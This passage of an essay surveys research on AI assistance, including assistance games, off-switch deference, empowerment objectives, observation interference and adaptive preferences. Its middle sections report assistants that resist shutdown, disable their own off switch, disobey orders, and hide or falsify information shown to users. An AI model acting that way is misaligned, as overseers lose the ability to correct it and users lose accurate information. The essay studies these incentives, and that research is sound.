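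Developers are already trying a modest version of this idea. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) uses language models to infer the motives behind what people do on their computers. An agent might infer that a student who gets a chatbot to do her homework loves the subject but has too many commitments, and protect time for learning in her calendar. Raters scored these inferences higher than an existing method's for depth (1.17 against −0.37, on a scale from −3 to 3) but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). Twelve people then let the system observe them for at least four days. They rated the actions it proposed as better at meeting their underlying needs and just as useful in the short term. These results are encouraging, but the trial was small and people could review and reject each proposal. The system is also meant to find patterns that users haven't noticed in themselves,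 which will be the hardest for them to check.

### The standards of a role

More information doesn't help when a person changes without learning anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that values can change through drift or deliberate choice, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. They blame much of the difficulty on four theses that they call preferentist:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a single scale of numbers can represent those preferences.
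- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI by that standard.
- An AI aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI aligned with many people maximises the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that matching preferences works for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are happy to trade quality against cost. They would have a general assistant instead follow the standards that suit its role.

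Lawyers and doctors already combine deference with concern for welfare. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a client decides whether to settle a case or plead guilty. Her lawyer must give candid advice, including advice she won't like, and must not help her commit fraud. A doctor must generally respect a competent adult's refusal of treatment, even if the patient will die, but doesn't have to prescribe antibiotics for a virus because the patient wants them. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets others decide for someone who can't understand or weigh the relevant information, but an unwise decision doesn't by itself show incapacity. A doctor's duty to defer therefore depends much more on whether the patient is able to decide than on whether she decides well.

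Different roles balance deference and welfare differently. Li observes that nurses may focus on holistic care and on speaking up for patients, and physicians on diagnosis and treatment, though both professions recognise autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Similarly, a hint system inside the student's game should probably just explain the level, while a tutor she has used all term to prepare for the exam should mention the time.

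Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good assistant as the standard for a general-purpose AI assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that what she wants in one situation carries over to another. When she faces a hard choice between options that may not be comparable, it helps her understand them and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It may put her lasting values ahead of an immediate request, but it lets those values change and doesn't manipulate them. It also refuses to harm other people for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already trains models on standards of this kind to some extent, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would want it themselves.

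This fits ordinary practice better than a search for the student's ideal self does. But the standards of a role can be wrong even when professionals have long agreed on them. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90 per cent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar survey in 1979, 97 per cent of doctors at a hospital in Rochester, New York, preferred to tell them. An assistant that followed the standards for a good doctor in 1961 would have deceived patients about having cancer.

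Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore have the people affected by an AI negotiate its standards. They need not have equal votes on everything. Copyright holders, for example, could veto a model that reproduces their stories, even if most users might enjoy it. If the parties can't agree, developers could use the standards they would agree to in a fair negotiation, or each party could run its own AI wherever this does little harm to others. The first option requires developers to predict the result of a negotiation that never happened, which raises some of the same problems as appealing to ideal selves. Separate AIs would work well for the student, since her bedtime mostly affects only her.

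Edelman and colleagues want AI to represent the reasons behind people's choices. If someone puts her career before her relationships, a list of her preferences would be the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Written principles can express more, but they leave too much open to interpretation. An assistant told to be helpful and asked for the answers to a take-home exam might supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts. Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", which would restrict what counts as a value and record how values support one another, much as a grammar restricts sentences without dictating what people say.

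Klingefjord and colleagues designed a process to find out how ChatGPT should answer difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Someone who begins by citing the Bible might, on reflection, care about whether the girl can talk to a mentor she trusts. Participants then judge which values it would be wiser to follow in that situation, and their judgements form a "moral graph" that ranks the values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

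An assistant with access to people's reasons could do better than one with access only to their choices. For example, the student might be playing the last level because she is with a friend who moves abroad tomorrow, or because she is avoiding her notes again. But the approach uses a model to determine what counts as a value, and the interviews filter out slogans like "pro-life", which some people would regard as an accurate name for what they care about most. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that it is still mostly theoretical.

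### Helping people act for themselves

An assistant could also leave the student's goals to her and try to increase what she is able to do. *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", describes an agent that doesn't carry a person to a goal but clears a path so that she can get there on her own. Empowerment is the amount of information that a person's actions carry about the future state of the world. If A is her action and S is the state that follows, this information is

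I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about S, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the person did. In the original 2005 definition, empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) that any way of acting could produce. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses "effective empowerment", which is the value of I(A; S) that the person's actual behavior produces.

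Suppose a woman on a grid can stay where she is or step north, south, east or west, but boxes block every side except the east. She can reach two squares, so her empowerment over one step is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. An assistant removes the boxes to the north and south. She can now reach four squares, and her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The assistant has helped her without knowing where she wants to go. If it had carried her to one of the four squares at random, her own actions would have made no difference and her empowerment would have been 0.

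Effective empowerment depends on her habits too. If she picks each of the five actions equally often, removing the boxes raises it from 0.72 bits to 1.92. But if she always steps east, her effective empowerment is 0 with or without the boxes, because an observer could have predicted where she would go.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, build on this idea to train coding assistants. They reason that an assistant should write the predictable parts of a program and leave the real decisions to the programmer. They cut existing programs at random points and have a language model estimate how probable each next piece of text was. Multiplying these probabilities shows how predictable a longer stretch is. Say the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The running product is

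0.9 → 0.81 → 0.65 → 0.19

With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop. Nobody has to rate its answers.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary model limited to short suggestions, and 78 per cent said they would enjoy using this assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the ordinary model's 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the ordinary model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. In simulations that used another language model in place of the programmer, training for empowerment raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 per cent over a baseline trained on the same programs. These are good results for a method that needs no human feedback, but they come from competition puzzles and a small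 group. The assistant would not suit someone who wants an entire program written for her, because it keeps returning decisions to the user.

### Useless options, bystanders and people who want fewer choices

Having more influence over the world is not always useful. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person with four possible goals and three time steps. One assistant blocks all four goals and gives her a board of seven useless switches. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so she has eight options:

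3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits

Another assistant freezes the board and lets her reach whichever goal she likes. She can arrive at any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or at none of them, which makes 13 possible histories:

log₂ 13 = 3.7 bits

An assistant that maximises empowerment would give her the switches.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid this by counting goals instead of states. They measure a person's power as

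log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + …)

where each C is her chance of attaining one possible goal if she tried, with a discount for delay. Four goals she is sure to attain give her 2 bits. Four goals with a 50 per cent chance each give her log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, so the assistant has a reason to make her options reliable as well as numerous.

The assistant also has a reason not to give her too many options. In the model, a person who chooses imperfectly among k options gets the one she intended with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how accurately she chooses. With β = 2, she gets the option she intended 60 per cent of the time from a menu of 6, but only 13 per cent of the time from a menu of 50. Her power is about 1.1 bits with the shorter menu and −0.2 bits with the longer one. For similar reasons, the assistant would sometimes ask her to confirm an order in case she gave it by mistake.

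Increasing one person's options can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants trained to help a user in 400 small grids that also contained a bystander. Depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a randomly acting assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander in place. The figure was 96 per cent when they tried to infer and serve the user's goal, and 27 per cent when they maximised the user's empowerment. Other assistants were trained to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This helped the bystander in 52 per cent of the grids where an assistant serving only the user had done harm, but the user reached fewer goals.

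This approach has the most trouble serving people who want fewer options. Suppose the student asks the assistant in the afternoon to lock her console until morning. The lock would reduce her empowerment at 1 a.m. from 1 bit, when she could either play or sleep, to zero. An assistant that looks further ahead might agree to the lock, because passing the exam will open up more careers than finishing the game. But a person who enters a monastery or gives away her savings may want fewer options for the rest of her life, and looking further ahead only makes the loss of options seem greater.

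Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to hesitate over irreversible requests but eventually obey, because never being able to carry out such a decision also limits a person's power. They also expect it to withhold the means of self-harm unless it believes the person will most probably not use them that way. The assistant would usually disable a button that destroys it, because the people who rely on it would permanently lose its help. This is paternalism to protect a person's future power. Someone who has thought hard about giving up that power can object to it for the same reason she would object to an assistant that protects her welfare.

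One proposed compromise is for the assistant to start with no view about a person's goals, then give more weight to goals that seem likely given her behaviour. If she asked it to lock her console, for example, it would give more weight to the goal of being asleep by two o'clock. As the assistant learns more, it does less to protect options she doesn't care about, and she relies more on it having understood her correctly.

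## Whether an assistant that shares our goals will defer to us

An assistant that relies on its own understanding of the student needs to let her correct its misunderstandings. Russell expects a machine to accept correction if its only goal is to give her what she wants and it is unsure what that is. The simplest mathematical model partly supports this, since such a machine defers to her as long as it estimates that she is less likely to be mistaken than it is.

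### How an assistance game works

The formal model behind Russell's idea comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper he co-wrote. It describes a game between a human and an assistant, with these parts:

- the possible states of the world, s
- the actions open to the human, a_H, and to the assistant, a_A
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
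- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), which scores what the two players do in each state
- a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants
- the probability of each starting state and each value of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

The game starts in a random state with a random value of θ, and only the human sees θ. Both players then look at the state and choose their actions. Each sees what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. Both get the reward R, though the assistant can't observe it. They repeat these steps, and each tries to maximize the total reward.

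For the student, θ might represent how much the last level matters to her compared with the exam. θ stays the same throughout the game, so the model doesn't cover assistants that change what people want. The assistant doesn't adopt her tastes. If she wants coffee, it wants her to have coffee but doesn't want any itself.

Because the players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn. Suppose a woman and her robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. She goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

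Say θ is 0.52. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one item of each kind, worth 1 in total, the robot concludes that she is almost indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items to gain 3.2 on the robot's. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues treated the human as part of the environment, so it could not represent this reason to teach the robot.

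These games are hard to solve because the assistant has to plan for everything the human might want and everything it might learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much faster method that also allows for human mistakes, but for years most experiments had only about ten possible goals.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of possible goals to more than 10^400. It trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plans. If the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and broke the rest. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. *Provably Optimal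 Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient methods for learning to play assistance games over many rounds. In the long run, these methods guarantee about 63 per cent of the reward that the best joint plan would have earned.

### When the assistant asks first

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same team as the 2016 paper, uses a very small assistance game to study deference. A robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0.

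Suppose the assistant is considering saving the student's game and closing it. This is worth +10 to her if she would rather stop and −10 if she would rather finish the level. The assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she would rather stop. If it closes the game at once, the expected value is

(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2

If it asks, and she always answers correctly, it closes the game only when she would rather stop:

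(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

An assistant that shares our goals should ask before acting when it is unsure whether the action would be good for us. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by letting a human decide whether it should act, provided she always chooses correctly. It does better whenever the action could be either good or bad for her, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

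Now suppose the student gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever she really prefers. The value of asking becomes

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This is greater than 2 only if e is less than 0.4. If she errs more often than that, the assistant closes the game without asking.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the assistant's own chance of being wrong. If the assistant assigns probability p to her wanting to stop, acting at once is worth 20p − 10 and asking is worth 10p − 10e, so asking is better when e is less than 1 − p, the assistant's chance of being wrong. An assistant that is 95 per cent confident therefore asks only if she errs less than 5 per cent of the time, and one that is certain has no reason to ask anyone who might err.

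A welfare-promoting assistant follows the same rule, as in the earlier calculation about the student's bedtime. But it counts her choice as a mistake when it is worse for her, while a preference-satisfying assistant counts it as a mistake when it isn't what she really wants.

The life-story experiment with GPT-5.4 allows a rough application of this rule to a current model. It suggests that a person's answer matches what she truly prefers about 85 per cent of the time, and that the model would be right about a given person's preference roughly 75 per cent of the time. The model should therefore ask, since the person's answer is more reliable than its own guess. If only satisfying people's preferences mattered, a model that was right 90 per cent of the time would do better to decide for them.

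The kind of mistake matters too. If temptation sometimes makes the student refuse wrongly but she never agrees by mistake, asking is worth 6 − 6e, and the assistant asks as long as she wrongly refuses less than two times in three. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which also favors asking. But they think a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give him an off switch, because the car's task is clear and he wouldn't know when to use the switch.

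An assistant's incentive to defer depends on how uncertain it is about what the human wants and how good she is at choosing it. Designers can't secure deference by making the assistant as uncertain as possible, because that makes it much less useful. In the paper's simulations, the loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The result also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about her in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. An assistant that had read a year of the student's messages might not need her answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons an uncertain AI might not defer. It might not value learning, and it might not be certain to learn our actual preferences.

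### Disobedience and mistaken models

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a person. The robot uses each order to learn what she wants, then decides whether to obey. They compared this robot with one that always obeys.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot always obeys a human only if she never makes mistakes. If she makes mistakes, the robot can serve her better by sometimes disobeying, and eventually it follows only the orders that are best by her own preferences. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience. But the robot also takes longer to learn what she wants, because her orders are less informative.

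This is a reasonable case for disobedience if the assistant has the right model of the student. But suppose it thinks she cares only about how many hours she sleeps. She can play for three more hours, play for one more hour or go to bed now. The assistant favors bed if it thinks she likes sleep, and three more hours of play if it thinks she dislikes it. Neither view makes one hour the best choice, so when she asks for one more hour, the assistant treats the request as a mistake. It can't represent her real reason, which is that her friend is online for another hour and moves abroad tomorrow.

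In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models of a person's preferences left out things she cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes served her worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant things obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but still served her better than a robot that always obeyed. Designers should therefore err toward including too many possible reasons for a person's choices rather than too few.

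A robot can also test its model. In one version, it obeyed the person's first ten orders but checked how many it would have followed on its own. If it would have refused many, it assumed its model was missing something and kept obeying. This test works for a robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain her orders and ignores its prior expectations, because such a robot should nearly always agree with a first order. Unlike the theoretically optimal robot, this kind of robot also behaves the same way if it is wrong about how error-prone she is. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

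Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an assistant with a mistaken model may ignore even an order to shut down. In his example, 10 per cent of assistants have a sign error in their reward function. Half the time, the error makes a loss of 50 for the human look like a gain of 54. These cases lower her average result by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so she should expect a net loss, whatever orders she gives. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty assistant calculates that obeying would deprive her of 54 points.

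If developers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human's expected gain is 0.9. But the loss returns if the assistant can avoid situations where the human can give the command. Carey would still rather depend on one small piece of code that developers can verify than on a flawless model of everything people might want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, using a small set of separate built-in utilities to guarantee that the agent lets people correct it. Carey and Milli and colleagues disagree mainly about how much designers should rely on the theorem about the perfectly informed robot, which neither side disputes.

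An assistant can be uncertain, serve a competent person and still be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The person wants one of two shapes. The first needs the next block at the side, while the second needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that she places blocks as if she were building alone, and starts out 30 per cent confident that she wants the first shape.

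She does want the first shape, so she puts her block at the side. Someone building the first shape would always do this, and someone building the second would do it half the time. The robot's confidence in the first shape becomes

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46

It still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it finishes that one. If she had put her block on top, it would have been even more confident that she wanted the second shape. So she can't get the shape she wants, even though she has made no mistake.

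Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that expects her to choose moves that inform it. If she had wanted the second shape, she would have put her block on top to remove all doubt, so a block at the side must mean she wants the first. They prove that in a certain class of games, a single move is enough to reveal the goal. A person can teach an assistant much more if it understands that she is trying to teach it, as with the woman who made one paperclip and one staple.

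Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated players who maximised reward built houses much faster than real Minecraft players and predicted their behaviour poorly. Combining imitation with planning worked better, but it used recordings of only five people. Modelling how people place blocks is easier than modelling how they decide whether to stay up late or leave a job, so an assistant's estimate of how often someone is mistaken deserves much less trust than the formulas imply.

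### Who decides when neither side knows everything

The results so far assume that the human can see everything relevant to her decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and show that an assistant may act without asking even if the human is perfectly rational and the two share exactly the same goals.

In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is old or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

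| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. If she has version 1.0, the average value of running the code is −1, so she says no. If she has version 2.0, the average is +2, so she says yes. The expected value is

(−1 + 5) / 4 = 1

Now suppose the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code:

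(3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75

This is the best the two can do. Because the assistant stays silent in the other cases, she can infer that the code is modern when it asks.

If either player knows everything the other knows, that player can safely make every decision. When each knows something the other doesn't, the effects of more information are hard to predict. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information makes the assistant ask her less often, and others in which letting the assistant send one more message does the same. More information never lowers the best result the two can achieve together, but it doesn't reliably give the human more control.

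### Why a helpful assistant might withhold information

An assistant can also influence a decision by changing what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as observation-interfering if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human more information. One observation is less informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state of the world could produce it from the other by removing detail or adding noise, but could not do the reverse.

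An assistant that shares a person's goal is often more open with her. Suppose it is installing software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. An experiment is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. If the assistant hides the result of the installation, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average and she shouldn't run it. If the assistant shows her the result, she runs the experiment only when the software works and gains 0.5 on average. An assistant that shares her goal therefore has a reason to show her an error message, while one trained by RLHF can have an incentive to hide it because it is rewarded for human approval.

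Emmons and colleagues nevertheless find three reasons why an assistant with exactly our goals might interfere with what we see.

An assistant may hide information from a user to pass on what it knows. For example, a woman asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can't tell her and can only remove items from the list. It removes the incompatible versions, so she can pick any that remain. She is better off than with the full list, although the assistant has hidden the fact that the other versions are available.

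The assistant has this reason to interfere even if the human plays perfectly. The reason disappears if the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't, or if it can tell her everything it knows. In practice, messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them, so the reason may remain even when the two can talk.

Whether the assistant is withholding information depends partly on what the user knows about it. If she knows that it always removes incompatible versions, the shorter list tells her something the full list wouldn't. Emmons and colleagues therefore also judge interference by the assistant's whole policy, its rule for acting in every situation. They prove that the user and the assistant always have a best joint plan with no interference in this broader sense.

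An assistant may also deceive a user to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two machines in a computing cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine is designed for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about who made the processor. Both available machines are designed for ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only the weaker preference. The assistant makes one look like a graphics machine and watches which one she picks. Later, it uses what it has learned to choose a machine for her.

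This reason disappears if she can tell the assistant what she prefers. Letting the assistant send messages to her is not enough, because she has the information it lacks. The reason also disappears if she plays optimally, since she could use her choice as a code, picking the first machine to mean that she likes graphics machines. But she and the assistant would need to agree on the code beforehand, and she might have to accept the machine she likes less. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They also point out that asking her before every decision would be tiresome.

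**To make her choice easier.** A user has to pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual says which setting is better and by how much. A short summary says only which is better, so its expected value is 4. She chooses with the same probabilities as a rater in the earlier RLHF formula with k = 1, so she errs less often when she knows of a larger difference in value. With the summary, she can expect

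4 × 0.982 = 3.93

With the full manual, she can expect

1/2 × (1 × 0.731) + 1/2 × (7 × 0.999) = 3.86

The assistant should therefore show her the summary. If she never made mistakes, both would give her 4, and the assistant would no longer have this reason to show it. Communicating would not help, since neither of them has private information to share.

The difference is tiny, and it depends on an odd feature of the model. In the model, someone who has read that one setting is better by 1 point still picks the other 27 per cent of the time. Real people might do better, or they might do worse because the manual is long. The example proves that the incentive can exist, but it is little help in estimating how strong it would be.

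In a simulation, Emmons and colleagues gave the assistant more control. A human chose one of five products, and the assistant could hide some of them. The human knew one quality of every product, and the assistant knew another quality of two of them. When the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products, leaving her only one. Hiding that many did her more harm when she chose more carefully, because it kept her from using what she knew.

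Emmons and colleagues call all this interference rather than deception, because it need not give anyone false beliefs. If the human knows the assistant's policy, or has an accurate idea of how likely different policies are, she can allow for the interference. Her beliefs become less certain but stay calibrated, so things she considers 70 per cent likely still happen about 70 per cent of the time.

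This distinction is sound in the model but may not hold for ordinary users. Few people know in detail how their assistant decides what to show them. Someone who picks a graphics machine that doesn't exist, without knowing that her assistant runs such tests, has been deceived in the everyday sense, even if she eventually benefits. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. That would keep most of the benefits in the software example, but telling the cluster user about the test would spoil the test.

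### Paternalism in the service of preferences

An assistant that serves only the student's preferences can do almost anything that a welfare-promoting assistant can. If it believes she is mistaken about what she wants, it can close her game without asking, refuse her orders or hide options from her. She may be unable to tell this from paternalism.

An assistant that aims to satisfy people's preferences can't override a preference that it accepts as the user's own. If a user wants help giving away her savings, and the assistant is convinced that she understands the facts and isn't acting on impulse, it has to help her, however bad it thinks the result will be for her. A welfare-promoting assistant can agree that she is informed and not impulsive, and still resist. The protection that a preference-based assistant gives users is worth having, but it is weakest for people with unusual reasons,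 because an assistant whose model can't account for a person's reason will treat her choice as an error.

Many people also want to make their own decisions, and an assistance game can include this preference. The reward function depends on what each player does as well as on the result, so it can give the student extra reward for deciding for herself. Call this c. The assistant should then ask about closing the game as long as

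6 − 10e + c > 2

With c = 3, the assistant keeps asking as long as she is wrong less than 70 per cent of the time. If she finds questions annoying, so that c = −3, it stops asking once she is wrong more than 10 per cent of the time.

This lets an assistant respect a person's autonomy without a theory of what is good for her, but only as much as she wants it to. If overruling a competent adult wrongs her whether or not she minds, her preferences can't be the assistant's only guide. Its designers would have to add a rule requiring it to ask her even when it is confident she will give the wrong answer.

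## Preferences shaped by limited options

An assistant that asks a person what she wants will learn little about the things she has given up hoping for. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster saw the fox as a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how far people get what they want. Since the fox thinks the grapes are sour, keeping them from him frustrates none of his desires. But he thinks so only because he expects never to have them, so his opinion is a poor reason to keep them from him.

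Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, called a preference adaptive if it has shifted to fit the options a person happens to have. For Elster, the lack of options has to cause the shift "behind his back", without the person intending it. He distinguishes this from a Stoic or a Buddhist setting out to want only what he can get, which he regards as rational planning of one's own character. Richard Holton, who wrote the preface to the 2016 edition, finds the fox in the fable a slightly inaccurate example. The fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and a helper could correct that mistake by letting him taste one, but there would be no mistake to correct if he had simply lost his appetite for grapes.

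It isn't obvious that either fox needs help. Elster opens his chapter "Sour grapes" with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends with the question of whether the fox didn't do better than complain.

### Losing an option and ceasing to want it

Suppose Ruth, at sixteen, wants to study engineering at university (A). Her second choice is an apprenticeship in a garage (B), and her last is a job in a supermarket (C):

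A > B > C

Then her father loses his job and the family can't afford university. Two years later Ruth tells her friends that engineers spend their lives in meetings. Her ranking is now

B > A > C

A charity then offers bursaries that would pay for the degree. Does the offer benefit her?

If her welfare is the satisfaction of her present preferences, it doesn't, because she can have her first choice without it. But almost any outcome could pass this test. If the garage had closed too, and Ruth had come to rank the supermarket first, she would still have had her first choice. Elster objects that if people's preferences adapt without limit, whatever we do will satisfy them, so a rule to satisfy preferences gives us no guidance. He also thinks the rule gives the wrong answer about the fox, who would have been better off with the grapes.

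Ruth used to rank the degree above the apprenticeship, and now she ranks them the other way round. The bursary would let her move from her second choice to her first by her old ranking, and would make no difference by her new one. The offer doesn't make her worse off by either ranking, since she can turn it down, so there is a good case for making it without deciding which ranking is really hers. The case for pushing her into the degree is much weaker, because she would be giving up her present first choice for her second. The rankings also conflict over how to spend the money if the charity could use it to buy tools for her apprenticeship instead.

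Two different changes could have produced the new ranking. If Ruth originally scored the degree at 9 and the garage at 6, she might have lowered the degree to 4 or raised the garage to 10, without changing the other score. In the first case, she has talked herself out of wanting the degree and gained nothing. In the second, she has found something she likes better than her original ambition, provided that her scores at sixteen and eighteen are on the same scale. A helper who knows only that she now ranks the garage above the degree can't tell which change happened.

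Suppose Ruth asks an AI assistant to help her apply to the garage. A request-following assistant writes the application. One that serves her informed preferences first tells her about the bursary, which she may not have heard of, and then helps with whichever application she wants. A welfare-promoting assistant has to judge whether the degree would be better for her, and its answer will depend on its theory of welfare. If it decides she has settled for too little, it might keep bringing up the degree after she has said no.

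### Contentment and capabilities

The stakes are higher when people get used to hunger or illness. The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to a 1944 survey of Indian widows and widowers, taken after the Great Bengal Famine. Begon gives the figures in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015). The widows had higher rates of malnutrition and related illness, but only 2.5 per cent described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. A government that surveyed equal numbers of each and shared out treatment in proportion to these complaints would have given about 95 per cent of it to the men.

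The survey recorded what people thought of their health, which isn't quite the same as what they wanted, but Sen has the same worry about desires. Someone who is hungry, ill and homeless can score well on desire fulfilment if she has learned to have "realistic" desires and "to take pleasure in small mercies".

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* explains that giving everyone the same resources isn't enough, because people differ in what they can do with them. A wheelchair, for example, is much less useful to someone in a town without ramps. Nussbaum wants everyone to have a set of central capabilities that includes nourishment, bodily health, practical reason and emotional attachments. People can then decide whether to use them. A fasting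 monk has the capability for nourishment because he could choose to eat, but the widows lacked it, however satisfied they said they were.

Nussbaum (2001) discussed the problem in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, part of a symposium on Sen's philosophy. According to Begon, she thinks Elster was wrong to judge preferences by how people came to have them. Most children who dream of being the world's best opera singer or basketball player give up the dream without ever deciding to, and are often better off for it. Nussbaum instead judges preferences by what people want. She discusses videos that an Indian organisation of self-employed women made to show other women what they could do with their lives. If the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day, nobody would have called the change progress. We approve of them because we already think that self-respect and earning one's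 own money are good.

If two women hold their preferences out of habit, and one wants a central capability while the other rejects it, Nussbaum counts only the first woman's preference. This is convincing for the capability to eat. But Nussbaum also hopes that people from many cultures will agree on the list of central capabilities, and their agreement is less impressive if she disregards those who reject an item. Begon instead counts the preferences of people who have had a capability, whether or not they value it. A woman's rejection of the capability to earn her own living then counts against including it only if she has had the chance to do so.

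Adaptation can also distort what people do with their capabilities. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, warns that a group with low aspirations may leave things off a list of capabilities because it assumes they are out of reach. Others may have an opportunity but believe it isn't meant for them. She cites Tania Burchardt's work on British people born in 1970, which found that among those who could have stayed in full-time education at sixteen, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. Robeyns also cites David Clark, whose 2009 review of evidence from development studies found "only limited support" for the claim that the poor adapt in this way. Researchers can show that deprived people choose differently on average, but not which individuals would have chosen otherwise.

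Even when deprivation has clearly affected a preference, the person may be right to have it. A widow might go hungry because she cares more about feeding her children, or because she expects them to look after her when she is old. Begon concludes that philosophers use "adaptive preference" both for preferences that are a poor guide to what is good for a person and for preferences that are a poor guide to what she is entitled to. The widow's may be only the second kind. A friend who helps her feed her children first and a government that refuses to cut her share of food because she asks for little could both be acting correctly. An assistant that works for one person is in the friend's position. An AI that allocates medical care is in the government's, and it would do harm if it treated satisfied patients as having no claim to care.

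### Misjudging other people's contentment

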